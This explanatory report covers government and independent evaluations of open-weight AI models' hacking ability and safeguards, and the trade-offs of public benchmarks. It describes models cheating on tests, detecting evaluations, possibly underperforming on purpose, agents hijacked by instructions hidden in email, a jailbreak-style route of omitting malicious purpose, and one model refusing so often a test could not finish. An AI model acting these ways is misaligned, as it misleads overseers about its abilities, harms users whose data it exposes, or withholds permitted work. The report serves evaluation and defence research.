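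On this scale, V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that if V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

This method's weakness is that it gives each model a single ability score, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking scores somewhere in between. CAISI weighted the five fields it tested equally, so hacking counted for no more than mathematics. Other tests or weights could give a different lag. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at about four months in the same period, half of CAISI's figure for V4 Pro.

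UK AISI tested only V4 Pro's hacking ability. On short tasks, V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a model five months older. On the long simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it came out. V4 Pro seems to have had many of the separate skills but more trouble combining them.

### What CAISI found about GLM-5.2

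CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers safeguards as well as capability. Z.ai had reported no results for hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, so outsiders had little other evidence on these.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall ability. It also matched Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking, as it had on UK AISI's short tasks.

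One of CAISI's hacking tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, it counts how many of 16 milestones a model reaches on the way to a full attack. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the milestones, GPT-5.5 reached 41% and Claude Mythos Preview reached 57%.

The safeguard results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. However, it never refused while working through ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve much of the same skill but no stated victim or crime. An attacker could therefore get a good deal of help by not mentioning the purpose of a request.

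In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the US models. CAISI measured how often the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. A detailed wrong answer would have counted against the safeguards as much as a correct one, so the scores don't measure how much the answers would have helped an attacker.

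CAISI also tested for agent hijacking, in which a model asked to sort someone's email, for example, obeys instructions hidden in a message to forward their private files to a stranger. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to design new attacks for each model, and GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed US models.

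This protection against hijacking may last longer after release than refusals do. A criminal who runs GLM-5.2 wants to remove its refusals, but someone who uses it to sort their email has no reason to make it easier to hijack.

CAISI did not test a version of the model with the refusals removed. It says its safeguard results "provide a lower bound" on how easily people could misuse the model, because they cover only prompting. The assessment is therefore a good guide to what an attacker could do at first by prompting the model, but not to what they could do after a month of fine-tuning it.

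### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. On July 23, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It is a rare case of a government result that came out while the developer could still have kept the weights private.

ExploitBench was one of the two main tests the institutes gave Kimi K3. Kimi K3 scored 32%, or about five of the 16 milestones for each flaw, while GLM-5.2 scored 24%, or about four. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious milestone, the ability to run arbitrary code on the target. The most capable models in the comparison reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

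The second test was "The Last Ones", UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack. Each model had ten attempts. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as step 11, Kimi K3 got to step 17, and the strongest US models got to step 28.5.

Kimi K3 also finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. Four closed models had done so before, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of their ten attempts. By a standard statistical calculation, one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps completed is therefore a better measure of the gap between the models, although TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge.

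The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, and it was deliberately built with a route through to the end, which a real network may not have.

The test had other limits. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only some of their usual tests. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models. They also switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the US models, so they compared Kimi K3 with those models' full ability rather than with their public versions.

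The test took place before the weights came out, when outsiders couldn't fine-tune the model, so it could not measure how dangerous a modified Kimi K3 would be. Moonshot then published the weights. The assessment had not specified a level of ability at which Moonshot should withhold them.

### What independent evaluators add

Independent groups often ask narrower questions than the government institutes do. SaferAI, a non-profit, tested whether GLM-5.2 would help with hacking and with biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. SaferAI also judged it to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability.

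This seems to contradict CAISI, which found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests. The results probably differ because CAISI's requests stated a malicious purpose, while dual-use tasks can look like ordinary research. CAISI also saw fewer refusals when it dropped the malicious wording. A refusal rate therefore means little unless the tester explains how they worded the requests.

SaferAI had the opposite problem with Claude Opus 4.7, which refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. CAISI avoided this with other closed models by testing versions with some safeguards switched off. Without that kind of access, an independent group may learn a lot about when a closed model refuses but almost nothing about what it could do if it didn't, whereas the group can study both with an open-weight model.

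Security companies have also tested GLM-5.2 for defensive use. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes results from two of them, Semgrep and Graphistry, which suggest that it can compete with other models at certain tasks, such as spotting flaws and investigating incidents. These tests don't show that it could match the best closed models at building attacks.

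In September, CAISI rated Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, the most capable open-weight model at hacking, as Fasano and colleagues report. In October, the security company Irregular had it attempt 13 simulated attacks, each with several stages. It completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). No openly available model had done better in Irregular's tests.

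Pogorelec reports that Irregular also caught the model cheating in separate tests. If a model finds the answer by breaking the rules of the test, an automatic scorer that checks only the answer will give it full marks for a skill it may not have. Testers also need to check how the model reached its answer, which takes much longer.

Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers work in public, so a fix can be visible in the source code before users receive the update that contains it.

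Unlike most of the other tests, this one involved real, widely used software. It also measured cost, which helps show who could afford an attack. Six releases of one browser are a small sample, and other software may be harder or easier to attack. But software makers can act on the result by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

### Do government testers get the best out of these models?

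Government institutes may underestimate unfamiliar models. A model's score depends partly on elicitation, meaning how well the tester's prompts, settings and software bring out its abilities. A tester in Washington or London may have only a few weeks to work out which settings suit a Chinese model, while its developer already knows.

The institutes' own reports partly support this concern. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models. On mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had written for GLM-5.2, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. If one short prompt can make that much difference, other testing choices probably affect scores too.

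CAISI downloads the weights and runs them on servers it rents, using the developer's recommended settings. It also repeats some of the developer's tests to check that it gets the same scores. It repeated GPQA-Diamond for V4 Pro and added a mathematics competition for GLM-5.2.

These checks would catch a badly installed model, but they may not catch poor elicitation on longer tasks, because both tests consist of separate questions with short answers. In a hacking or programming task, the model has to use tools over many steps, and the software that connects it to those tools can affect how well it does. CAISI uses the same general-purpose software for every model on most of these tasks. That makes the comparison consistent, but the software may suit some models better than others. V4 Pro's largest deficits included hacking and programming tasks of this kind, for which CAISI's checks are least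 informative.

ExploitBench gives a better check because it is also a long task and Z.ai has published its own scores. Z.ai reports 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to news.baeke.info (2026). CAISI's first assessment gave a slightly lower score of 21.4%, and its joint test with UK AISI gave 24%, almost the same as Z.ai's.

Z.ai's results for GLM-5.3 also agree with those of Japan's AI Safety Institute. Z.ai scored the model at 54.4%, more than twice its score for GLM-5.2. The institute published its own evaluation on October 30 and found that the model's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

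UK AISI also tested models with a budget of 50 million tokens (pieces of text) per task, instead of 2.5 million, on its full set of 96 short tasks. The open-weight models still matched the same closed models as before, so the smaller budget doesn't explain the gap UK AISI measured.

The evidence suggests government testers underestimate these models, but usually only slightly when they follow the developer's advice. The true lag is probably a little shorter than they report. The eight-month estimate for V4 Pro is the most doubtful, because it differs so much from DeepSeek's figure and nobody has shown how much of the difference comes from the choice of tests.

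Poor elicitation is a smaller problem than the lack of worst-case testing. A better prompt might raise a score by a few points, but removing a model's refusals could make its biology safeguards irrelevant. The public government assessments of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 include no tests with refusals removed.

### What a test after release can still change

Apart from the Kimi K3 test, the main outside results arrived weeks after the weights.

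| Model | Tester | Weights | Results | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | 36 days after |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | June 16, 2026 | July 17, 2026 | 31 days after |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | July 27, 2026 (planned) | July 23, 2026 | 4 days before |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | About August 28, 2026 | September 17, 2026 | About 20 days after |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI (Firefox study) | About August 28, 2026 | October 29, 2026 | About 62 days after |

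Part of the delay comes after testing ends. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 but did not publish it for another nine days. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. CAISI's results still came almost three weeks too late to affect that release.

Late results can still influence who uses a model and how. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, to support testing AI systems when federal agencies buy them. A hospital that reads about GLM-5.2's weak refusals can add its own filters before letting patients use the model.

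Hosting companies can do the same for their customers. This matters most for the largest models, which few people can run themselves. Kimi K3's licence also gives Moonshot some influence over these companies, because it requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. But none of this would stop an attacker who runs the model on their own servers.

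Evaluators who test a model after its release can also check how widely it has spread. A month after the release of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found that it had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had a month after its own release. Download counts miss copies shared elsewhere, and a capable attacker needs only one copy, but the counts help defenders decide which models to study first.

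Late results are also useful to other developers. A company that judges its next release by marginal risk needs to know how dangerous existing models are, and the original developer's results may be incomplete or too favourable. If outsiders find that a published model is weaker than its developer said, a rival has less reason to claim that its own release adds nothing new. Defenders have more to prepare for if the model turns out to be stronger, and they have to start when it is already in circulation.

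## Do freely available benchmarks help safety work?

Freely available benchmarks help outsiders check a developer's claims about its model and save small teams months of building their own tests. But developers can train on a published test, so it becomes a worse measure over time. In a 2026 comparison, open-weight models were about four to six months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

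### Inspect and its public collection

Several of the groups that test open-weight models use Inspect, a free toolkit for running evaluations that UK AISI released in May 2024. A tester chooses the tasks, the model and the scorer. Inspect runs the tasks, gives the model any tools it needs, logs each step and calculates the score. If the model has to run code, Inspect can run that code in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the tester's other systems. Testers can switch models by changing one setting, which makes it easy to give many models the same test.

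Apollo Research had already built its own framework and run tens of thousands of test samples on it. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that the group switched to Inspect after a three-month trial, partly to avoid duplicating other people's work. METR has built a platform for larger evaluations on top of Inspect, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. CAISI used Inspect's standard agent software for its programming and hacking tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The playbook, released in June 2026, covers the rest of what a testing team needs, such as ways to contain risky tests and host the largest open-weight models. By then, more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect, up from just over 50 when UK AISI announced a public collection of tests for it in November 2024.

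That collection, Inspect Evals, began as a joint project of UK AISI, the Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact, a London organisation. It had more than 90 evaluations in September 2025, according to Arcadia Impact's *inspect evals* (2025), and more than 120 by May 2026, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. The non-profit Generality Labs now maintains it. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) lists three main groups of users: researchers who study evaluation itself, analysts who prepare results for decision-makers, and technical teams that want to compare their internal results with standard benchmarks.

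UK AISI's *Evals* catalogue also includes tests from outside the collection. It lists 14 cybersecurity tests, about 20 safeguard tests and more than 70 coding tests. Cybench, for example, has 39 professional-level challenges from hacking competitions. AgentHarm measures whether a model will carry out malicious requests, such as committing fraud. Most of the catalogue, however, measures general ability in subjects such as programming, science and mathematics, which interests AI developers at least as much as it does safety researchers.

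The tests themselves need little hardware. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) recommends 100 gigabytes of free disk space, and most of the tests run with half a gigabyte of memory. A small team that pays a hosting company to run the model can therefore run most of them on a laptop.

### What people can do with a free test

Anyone with access to a model can check its score on a public benchmark by rerunning the benchmark. Testers also use public benchmarks to check their own work. Arcadia Impact lists confirming that a new model is set up properly before a testing exercise and investigating surprising results during one.

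Public tests also make it possible to compare companies. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, June 2025) examined how eight AI companies tested their models for biological risk. Ho and Berg found that outsiders rarely knew how one company's model would do on another company's private test. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini was about as capable overall as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but nobody knew how it would have done in Anthropic's trial of whether a model helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon.

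Outsiders couldn't properly interpret the results of that trial even for Anthropic's own model. People using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score. That would be 125%, but Anthropic did not explain whether scores could go above 100%. Some secrecy about biological weapons is sensible, but disclosing the range of possible scores would give little help to anyone trying to make them.

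Ho and Berg found no published information on whether four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had run biological evaluations. Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek were publishing open-weight models, so anyone could have downloaded them and run the public tests.

A company that can't afford to design its own tests can use free ones to check whether its defences work. AgentDojo has 1,014 cases that test whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent during tasks such as booking travel. The company can run them before and after adding a filter to measure how much it helps. It can then run XSTest, which includes 250 harmless requests that a model should not refuse, to check that the filter hasn't made the model too quick to refuse. AgentHarm, which tests whether agents refuse harmful tasks, would not reveal this problem, because a model that refused everything would get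 a perfect score.

Two groups can run the same benchmark and get scores that are hard to compare. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, tend to be lower than other testers', probably because it uses different prompts, software and limits on how much text a model can process. Free tests can also be faulty. Arcadia Impact surveyed users at UK AISI and CAISI, who reported evaluations that crashed, tools set up badly and models that cheated without anyone noticing. Many users therefore check the tests themselves, which takes some of the time sharing was supposed to save.

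Funding is part of the problem. For September to November 2025, Arcadia Impact expected £53,000 from UK AISI, enough for 1.2 full-time staff. It had asked for enough to fund three, and had to raise another $50,000 from donors. In May 2026, the Inspect Evals collection stopped accepting code for new evaluations. It now links to code that other people maintain, and describes its checks on that code as "fairly minimal". This makes tests easier to share, but users have to do more checking themselves.

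### Christiano's case for sharing

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued more broadly that sharing tasks, testing software and results reduces the risk from powerful AI, even if it also speeds up AI development. He was mainly concerned with AI systems escaping human control. The organisation he founded had set up the evaluation team that later became METR, and the team was then deciding how much to publish.

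Christiano first considered the downside of speeding up AI progress. The tests were for agents, language models that use tools and work through a task in steps. He thought agents were a relatively safe way to build powerful AI, because people can read the steps. He also thought that neglecting them was dangerous. If few people improved agents now, easy improvements would pile up, and developers would make them all in a rush once investment arrived. He therefore expected faster progress now to slow later progress somewhat.

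This can be written as a small calculation. Suppose that sharing a test speeds up AI by one day now. Let *r* be the fraction of that day that slower progress gives back later, and let *w* be the value of a day later compared with a day now. Then

net effect = *r* × *w* − 1

Christiano guessed that *r* was about 0.5. He put *w* at about 2 or more, because researchers would have more dangerous systems to study by then and governments would be paying more attention. With *w* at 2, the result is zero, so the speed-up does no harm overall. He was open to values of *r* from 0 to 0.9, which, with *w* still at 2, would give a range from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days.

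Christiano argued that developers who underestimate their models won't protect them properly, and that governments are unlikely to act without evidence of danger. He thought a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. AI developers already know their models well, so published results mostly inform everyone else. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times greater than the harm from faster progress.

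The first part of the argument is weaker now than when it was made. Critics replied at the time that developers would train agents on whole tasks and reward them for the final result, which would reduce the incentive to work in steps that people can follow. UK AISI's catalogue now includes several collections of tasks described as being for both testing models and training them in roughly this way. Agents are also no longer neglected, so fewer easy improvements probably remain, and *r* is probably lower than in 2023. If *r* is now 0.2 and *w* is still 2, the speed-up loses 0.6 of a day for every day gained.

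The second part has held up better, and it can support sharing on its own if the benefits are nearly as large as Christiano guessed. Test results have changed what companies do. Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because its evaluations could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons. Ho and Berg considered the added protections largely justified, though they thought the evidence for actual danger was weak. But results don't always have this effect. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 after two governments had reported that it could attack weakly defended networks.

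Another objection was that companies might compete for the highest score on a dangerous-capability test. One proposed remedy was publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. This would still warn the public about what AI can do. But a developer deciding whether to release an open-weight model needs to know what existing open-weight models can do, and couldn't learn that from anonymous results.

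Christiano's argument is much stronger for sharing results than for sharing tasks. A minister can learn from a result without seeing the questions, which a developer would need in order to train on the test. Sharing some tasks is still worthwhile, because otherwise outsiders have to trust the people who report the results. But Christiano's estimate did not include the damage publication does to the test, and it was not mainly about misuse of the test material.

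### How much AI companies rely on benchmarks

This damage matters more if companies base their safety decisions on benchmarks. In an analysis published through Epoch AI on June 13, 2025, Ho and Berg counted how many of three companies' biological risk tests were benchmarks. They defined a benchmark as a set of questions with fixed answers that a computer can mark.

| Company | Models | Biological risk tests | Benchmarks | Share |
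|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 4 | 80% |

These percentages are based on very few tests. If OpenAI had dropped one of its benchmarks, its share would have fallen to a third. Ho and Berg also counted four parts of one biology benchmark as a single test, and counting them separately would raise Anthropic's share to 7 out of 13, or 54%. Some of the benchmarks were private, so the shares don't show how much the companies relied on public ones. All of these models date from the first half of 2025, and the companies may well use a different mix of tests now.

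Ho and Berg's warning about saturation matters more than the percentages. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Most of the public biology benchmarks were already saturated. The main exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while the best model, o3, scored 43.8%.

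Even a model that outscores the experts on written questions may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon, because the amateur would also need a laboratory and hands-on skill, which the questions don't measure. A low score is easier to interpret. If a model does badly on an easy public test, even after the testers have removed its refusals, it probably adds little danger. Once most new models pass that test, companies need harder ones to get the same reassurance.

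### What a test loses when it becomes public

Contamination is the best-known problem. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's 100 questions on its own, but its training data includes the answers to 30 of the 100, chosen at random. The model gets all 30 right, plus 60% of the other 70, which is 42, so it scores 72 instead of 60. If the best models improve by two points a month on this test, the extra 12 points make the model look six months more advanced than it is.

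A developer can also raise a model's benchmark score without copying any of the questions. It can train the model on similar problems, or try many versions of its training method and keep the one that scores best. This may teach the model something useful, but the score will probably improve more than the model's ability to do other work.

Private tests also saturate as models improve, but publishing a test can speed this up. In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, all four models compared scored between 90% and 100% on three mathematics competitions. V4 Pro scored 97%, 96% and 96%, and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, 96% and 99%. From these results alone, the two models would seem nearly equal. But on a set of abstract puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation mostly keeps private, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

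Models may also detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research reported in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often detected when it was in alignment evaluations, which test how a model behaves. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will get a misleadingly good score. Publishing a test probably makes it easier to detect, because the tasks and articles about them can end up in training data. But a private test can also look artificial, so keeping it secret solves only part of the problem.

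The harm from these errors depends on what the test measures. Training on a safeguard test is especially worrying, because it can make a model look safer than it is. A developer could train its model to refuse the forbidden requests in StrongREJECT, a public test of how well jailbreaks work, and the model might still answer similar requests worded differently.

Contamination in a dangerous-capability test makes a model look more dangerous than it is. This can lead people to underestimate the marginal risk of other models, because a company can point to an existing model's inflated hacking score and argue that its own, more capable model adds no risk.

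Some public benchmarks deal with contamination by changing their questions. LiveBench regularly adds new ones, and LiveCodeBench collects recent problems from programming competitions. This works well when new problems are easy to get, but it is much harder for a hacking test built around expensive, undisclosed flaws in real software. Changing the questions also makes it harder to compare new scores with old ones.

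### Why open-weight models do better on public tests

The 2026 comparison covered 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. The researchers, who run one of the private benchmarks, set a series of thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, they measured the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open-weight model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on September 12, 2024 and passed several thresholds that DeepSeek's R1 passed on January 20, 2025. Each of these thresholds counted as a gap of about 4.3 months.

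The researchers used about 110 of these measurements to estimate that the gap is now roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Both gaps were smallest around the release of R1 and have grown since, so the public tests seem to have tracked the trend despite showing a smaller gap. In hacking, however, UK AISI's estimate of the gap shrank between 2025 and July 2026.

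The researchers suspect that open-weight developers remove fewer test questions from their training data, train their models to do well on public tests, or both. The results fit that explanation, but several other factors could have contributed.

The way testers run open-weight models may explain part of the gap between their scores on public and private benchmarks. People with a private benchmark often avoid the developer's own service to keep the developer from storing their questions. They pay another hosting company instead, and it may run the model slightly less well. This would lower open-weight models' scores mainly on private tests. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and the model still fell well behind on CAISI's private programming test.

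The public and private benchmarks also measure different skills. The gap was largest in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so nobody can tell from this data whether secrecy or the subject made the difference. Other results suggest that the subject matters. GLM-5.2 was not far behind on the hacking tests that UK AISI built itself, while V4 Pro did badly on CAISI's public hacking puzzles.

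The scores also came from different sources. Only three of the nine public benchmarks had scores that all came from a single independent tester. For several others, the researchers had to use scores that developers had reported or submitted. If open-weight developers chose more flattering settings than developers of closed models did, the gap on public tests would look smaller even without contamination.

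Some of the private benchmarks weren't completely private. OpenAI has had access to questions from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. Closed developers may also have seen some of the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles, because testers have to send the questions to the companies' servers. If those companies used what they saw, their models' scores would be too high, and the gap between closed and open-weight models on private benchmarks would look too large. Benchmarks also tend to include more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass a threshold early through luck.

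Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. CAISI's results also suggest this, and CAISI avoided the hosting problem. But the whole difference of about four months can't be attributed to contamination, because nobody has separated its effect from those of the other causes. A good way to measure that effect would be to write one large set of questions, publish a random half and test new models on both halves a year later. The two halves would cover the same skills, and the same people would run them, so a model that did much better on the published half would almost certainly have benefited from its publication.

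### Which tests need to stay hidden

A test can be public if nobody gains much by cheating on it, or if cheating wouldn't affect the conclusion. A tester checking whether a model is installed properly only needs to get the same score as the developer, so it doesn't matter if the model has memorised some answers. A researcher comparing two filters on the same model can also use a public test, provided nobody built either filter around its questions.

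Hidden questions are necessary when the developer benefits from a particular score and can train the model to get it.

| Purpose | Is a public test good enough? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a model is installed properly | Yes | The tester only has to match a known score |
| Learning to build evaluations | Yes | The code and examples are useful whatever the score |
| Comparing defences on one model | Usually | Both defences face the same questions |
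| Ruling out a dangerous skill | Yes, if the model clearly fails with its refusals removed | Contamination would normally raise the score |
| Ranking models from different developers | No | Some developers may have trained on the test |
| Measuring how far open-weight models lag | No | A small inflation can look like several months of progress |
| Deciding whether safeguards are good enough for release | No | The developer can train the model to refuse the known requests |

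A low score doesn't rule out a skill if the model recognised the test and did badly on purpose, so testers should read the model's written reasoning as well as its score.

Outsiders can't see whether a hidden test is any good, which is a serious drawback. Ho and Berg think companies have an incentive to test or report too little, and suggest that people may have more reason to trust independent testers such as UK AISI, CAISI and SecureBio. Such a tester can earn that trust by publishing its scoring method and some sample tasks, and by choosing its benchmarks in advance, as CAISI did for V4 Pro.

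## Can a free evaluation suite help someone cause harm?

A free evaluation suite can help someone cause harm if it contains dangerous knowledge, gives a model practice at a harmful skill, or shows attackers which models are easiest to misuse. A hacking test can also do damage by accident if the model gets out of its sandbox. There is good evidence that training on public tests can make models better at hacking, and one serious accident has already happened. The concerns about dangerous knowledge in test questions and about results that help attackers choose a model rest mostly on reasoning about what attackers might do.

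### What questions and answers give away

A test of dangerous knowledge has to contain some of that knowledge, at least in its answers. How much this matters depends on what a reader could already find elsewhere.

According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 expert virologists helped develop the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory work. Many questions came from obscure problems in the experts' own experiments, and the writers tried to make them hard to answer with a web search. Published virology is also so full of jargon that most outsiders can't follow it. If someone posted the whole test with its answers, readers would probably gain some know-how they couldn't easily get from journals.

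But each answer solves one problem in one experiment. A reader would still need to know how to do the rest, and someone who knows that probably has laboratory training already. AI models also offer much of the same help. In spring 2025, the best model scored about twice the experts' average, and newer models probably do better. A person who wanted help with an experiment would usually learn more by asking a model, which can answer follow-up questions.

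The test measures models' knowledge rather than what a person could learn by reading it, so its results can't show how much a leaked answer key would help someone cause harm. AI Frontiers describes no case of anyone using the questions to cause harm.

Publishing transcripts of models' answers could do more harm than publishing the test questions. If a test asks for a long plan instead of a choice between options, a strong model's best answer may be close to a set of instructions.

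Hacking suites usually add less new knowledge, because their makers build them from flaws that are already public. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an AI agent receives a known software flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. The software's developers had fixed every flaw before it entered the benchmark. The researchers also removed details of how to carry out the attack from some descriptions, and many tasks have no complete solution to copy.

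A fix protects only the people who install it, so attackers can still exploit old flaws on some machines. But they can study the fixes without the benchmark, as the test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox showed.

A suite built around undisclosed flaws, like the one EquiStamp's client wanted, would be much more dangerous. If someone leaked it, attackers would learn about weaknesses that the software's makers might not have fixed or even known about.

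### Test tasks as training exercises

Developers often improve models through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a scorer rewards the successful attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make similar behaviour more likely. This requires tasks, an environment and an automatic scorer, and many evaluation suites contain all three.

CyberGym is a public benchmark with 1,507 tasks from 188 open-source projects. In each task, the model gets a program with a known bug and must produce an input that triggers it. In August 2025, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang et al., 2025) listed CyberGym among the hacking environments that had no tasks set aside for training, but less than a year later another group was training on it.

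That group was Du, Luu and colleagues, who describe their work in *Mastermind* (2026). They used 260 CyberGym tasks to train a planner, a fairly small Qwen model that suggests where to look for the bug and what to try. A second model, whose weights never change, carries out the plan. The researchers kept 200 other tasks for testing. The results below are from tests in which GPT-5.5 carried out the plans.

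| Method | Tasks solved out of 200 |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 47 |
| Eight independent attempts | 126 |
| Repeated attempts, with notes on earlier failures | 154 |
| Repeated attempts, with notes and the trained planner | 169 |

Most of the improvement over a single attempt came from trying again and keeping notes, neither of which required training. Training the planner added 15 tasks, or 7.5 percentage points. Some of that gain could be luck, but the same planner also raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 45% to 60% and the open-weight GLM-5.1's from 58.5% to 71%.

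These gains may not carry over fully to unfamiliar software. CyberGym averages eight tasks per project, so many of the test bugs probably came from projects that also appeared in the training tasks. In addition, triggering a bug is only an early step in an attack.

Zhuo and colleagues took their training material from a public archive that Arizona State University runs for teaching. They turned 658 challenges from old hacking competitions into automatically scored environments, after removing three that also appeared in their tests. Two existing models solved 274 of the challenges. The researchers then trained open-weight Qwen3 models on 486 records of successful attempts, which raised the models' scores on three hacking benchmarks by up to 9.9 points. The best of these models solved 31.9% of the test challenges.

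Published solutions made the training data easier to produce. The researchers found explanations by human competitors for about 23% of the challenges. Giving these to a model as hints raised its success rate by up to 64% in relative terms. A suite that includes worked solutions is therefore more useful for training than one that includes only tasks.

Training a model on a small suite may stop improving its general skill after a point. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes training a model to gain administrator rights on Linux computers. Before reinforcement learning, the model succeeded in 76% of test runs within 20 rounds, and at its best it reached 90%. With further training, it kept succeeding on the training tasks but did worse on the test tasks, a sign that it was learning the details of the training tasks instead of a general skill.

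One way to get more variety is to publish a program that generates tasks. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) describes one that covers 50 families of code-breaking puzzles and randomises the details of each. Its makers intended it for both training and testing, and found that training on it improved their agents. But a generator doesn't guarantee lasting progress. The Linux model also trained on automatically generated environments, and its test results still got worse.

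### Can developers manage without a public suite?

Large developers can build this kind of training material themselves, so withholding a suite may not slow them down much. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes an example. Xiaomi wanted its models to learn to trigger bugs, the skill that CyberGym measures. It turned to the public records of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs to find bugs. Those records contain tens of thousands of confirmed bugs, many times more than CyberGym does.

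Xiaomi also wrote its own scorer because it found that CyberGym's could reject correct answers or change its result for reasons unrelated to the bug. Some of CyberGym's task descriptions were also too vague or wrong. Such errors make test scores less accurate, and in training they teach the model the wrong behavior. Xiaomi used CyberGym only to measure the finished models, after correcting CyberGym's environments.

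The public benchmark may still have saved Xiaomi some work by giving it a design to examine and improve. ExploitGym also builds on CyberGym, which supplied many of its tasks. A free suite can therefore make the next one easier to build, even if nobody trains a model on the original tasks.

A free evaluation suite used to save small groups more work than it does now. Zhuo and colleagues say that setting up one of their hacking challenges by hand can take an expert up to an hour. At that rate, all 658 would take about 16 weeks of full-time work. Their automated system takes half a second per challenge, or less than six minutes in total. It still needs suitable public material to start from, but it shows how quickly the time needed to build environments is falling.

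The training studies measured test scores, so they can't show whether anyone has used a model trained this way in a real attack. The same week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios covered the attack without connecting it to any evaluation suite.

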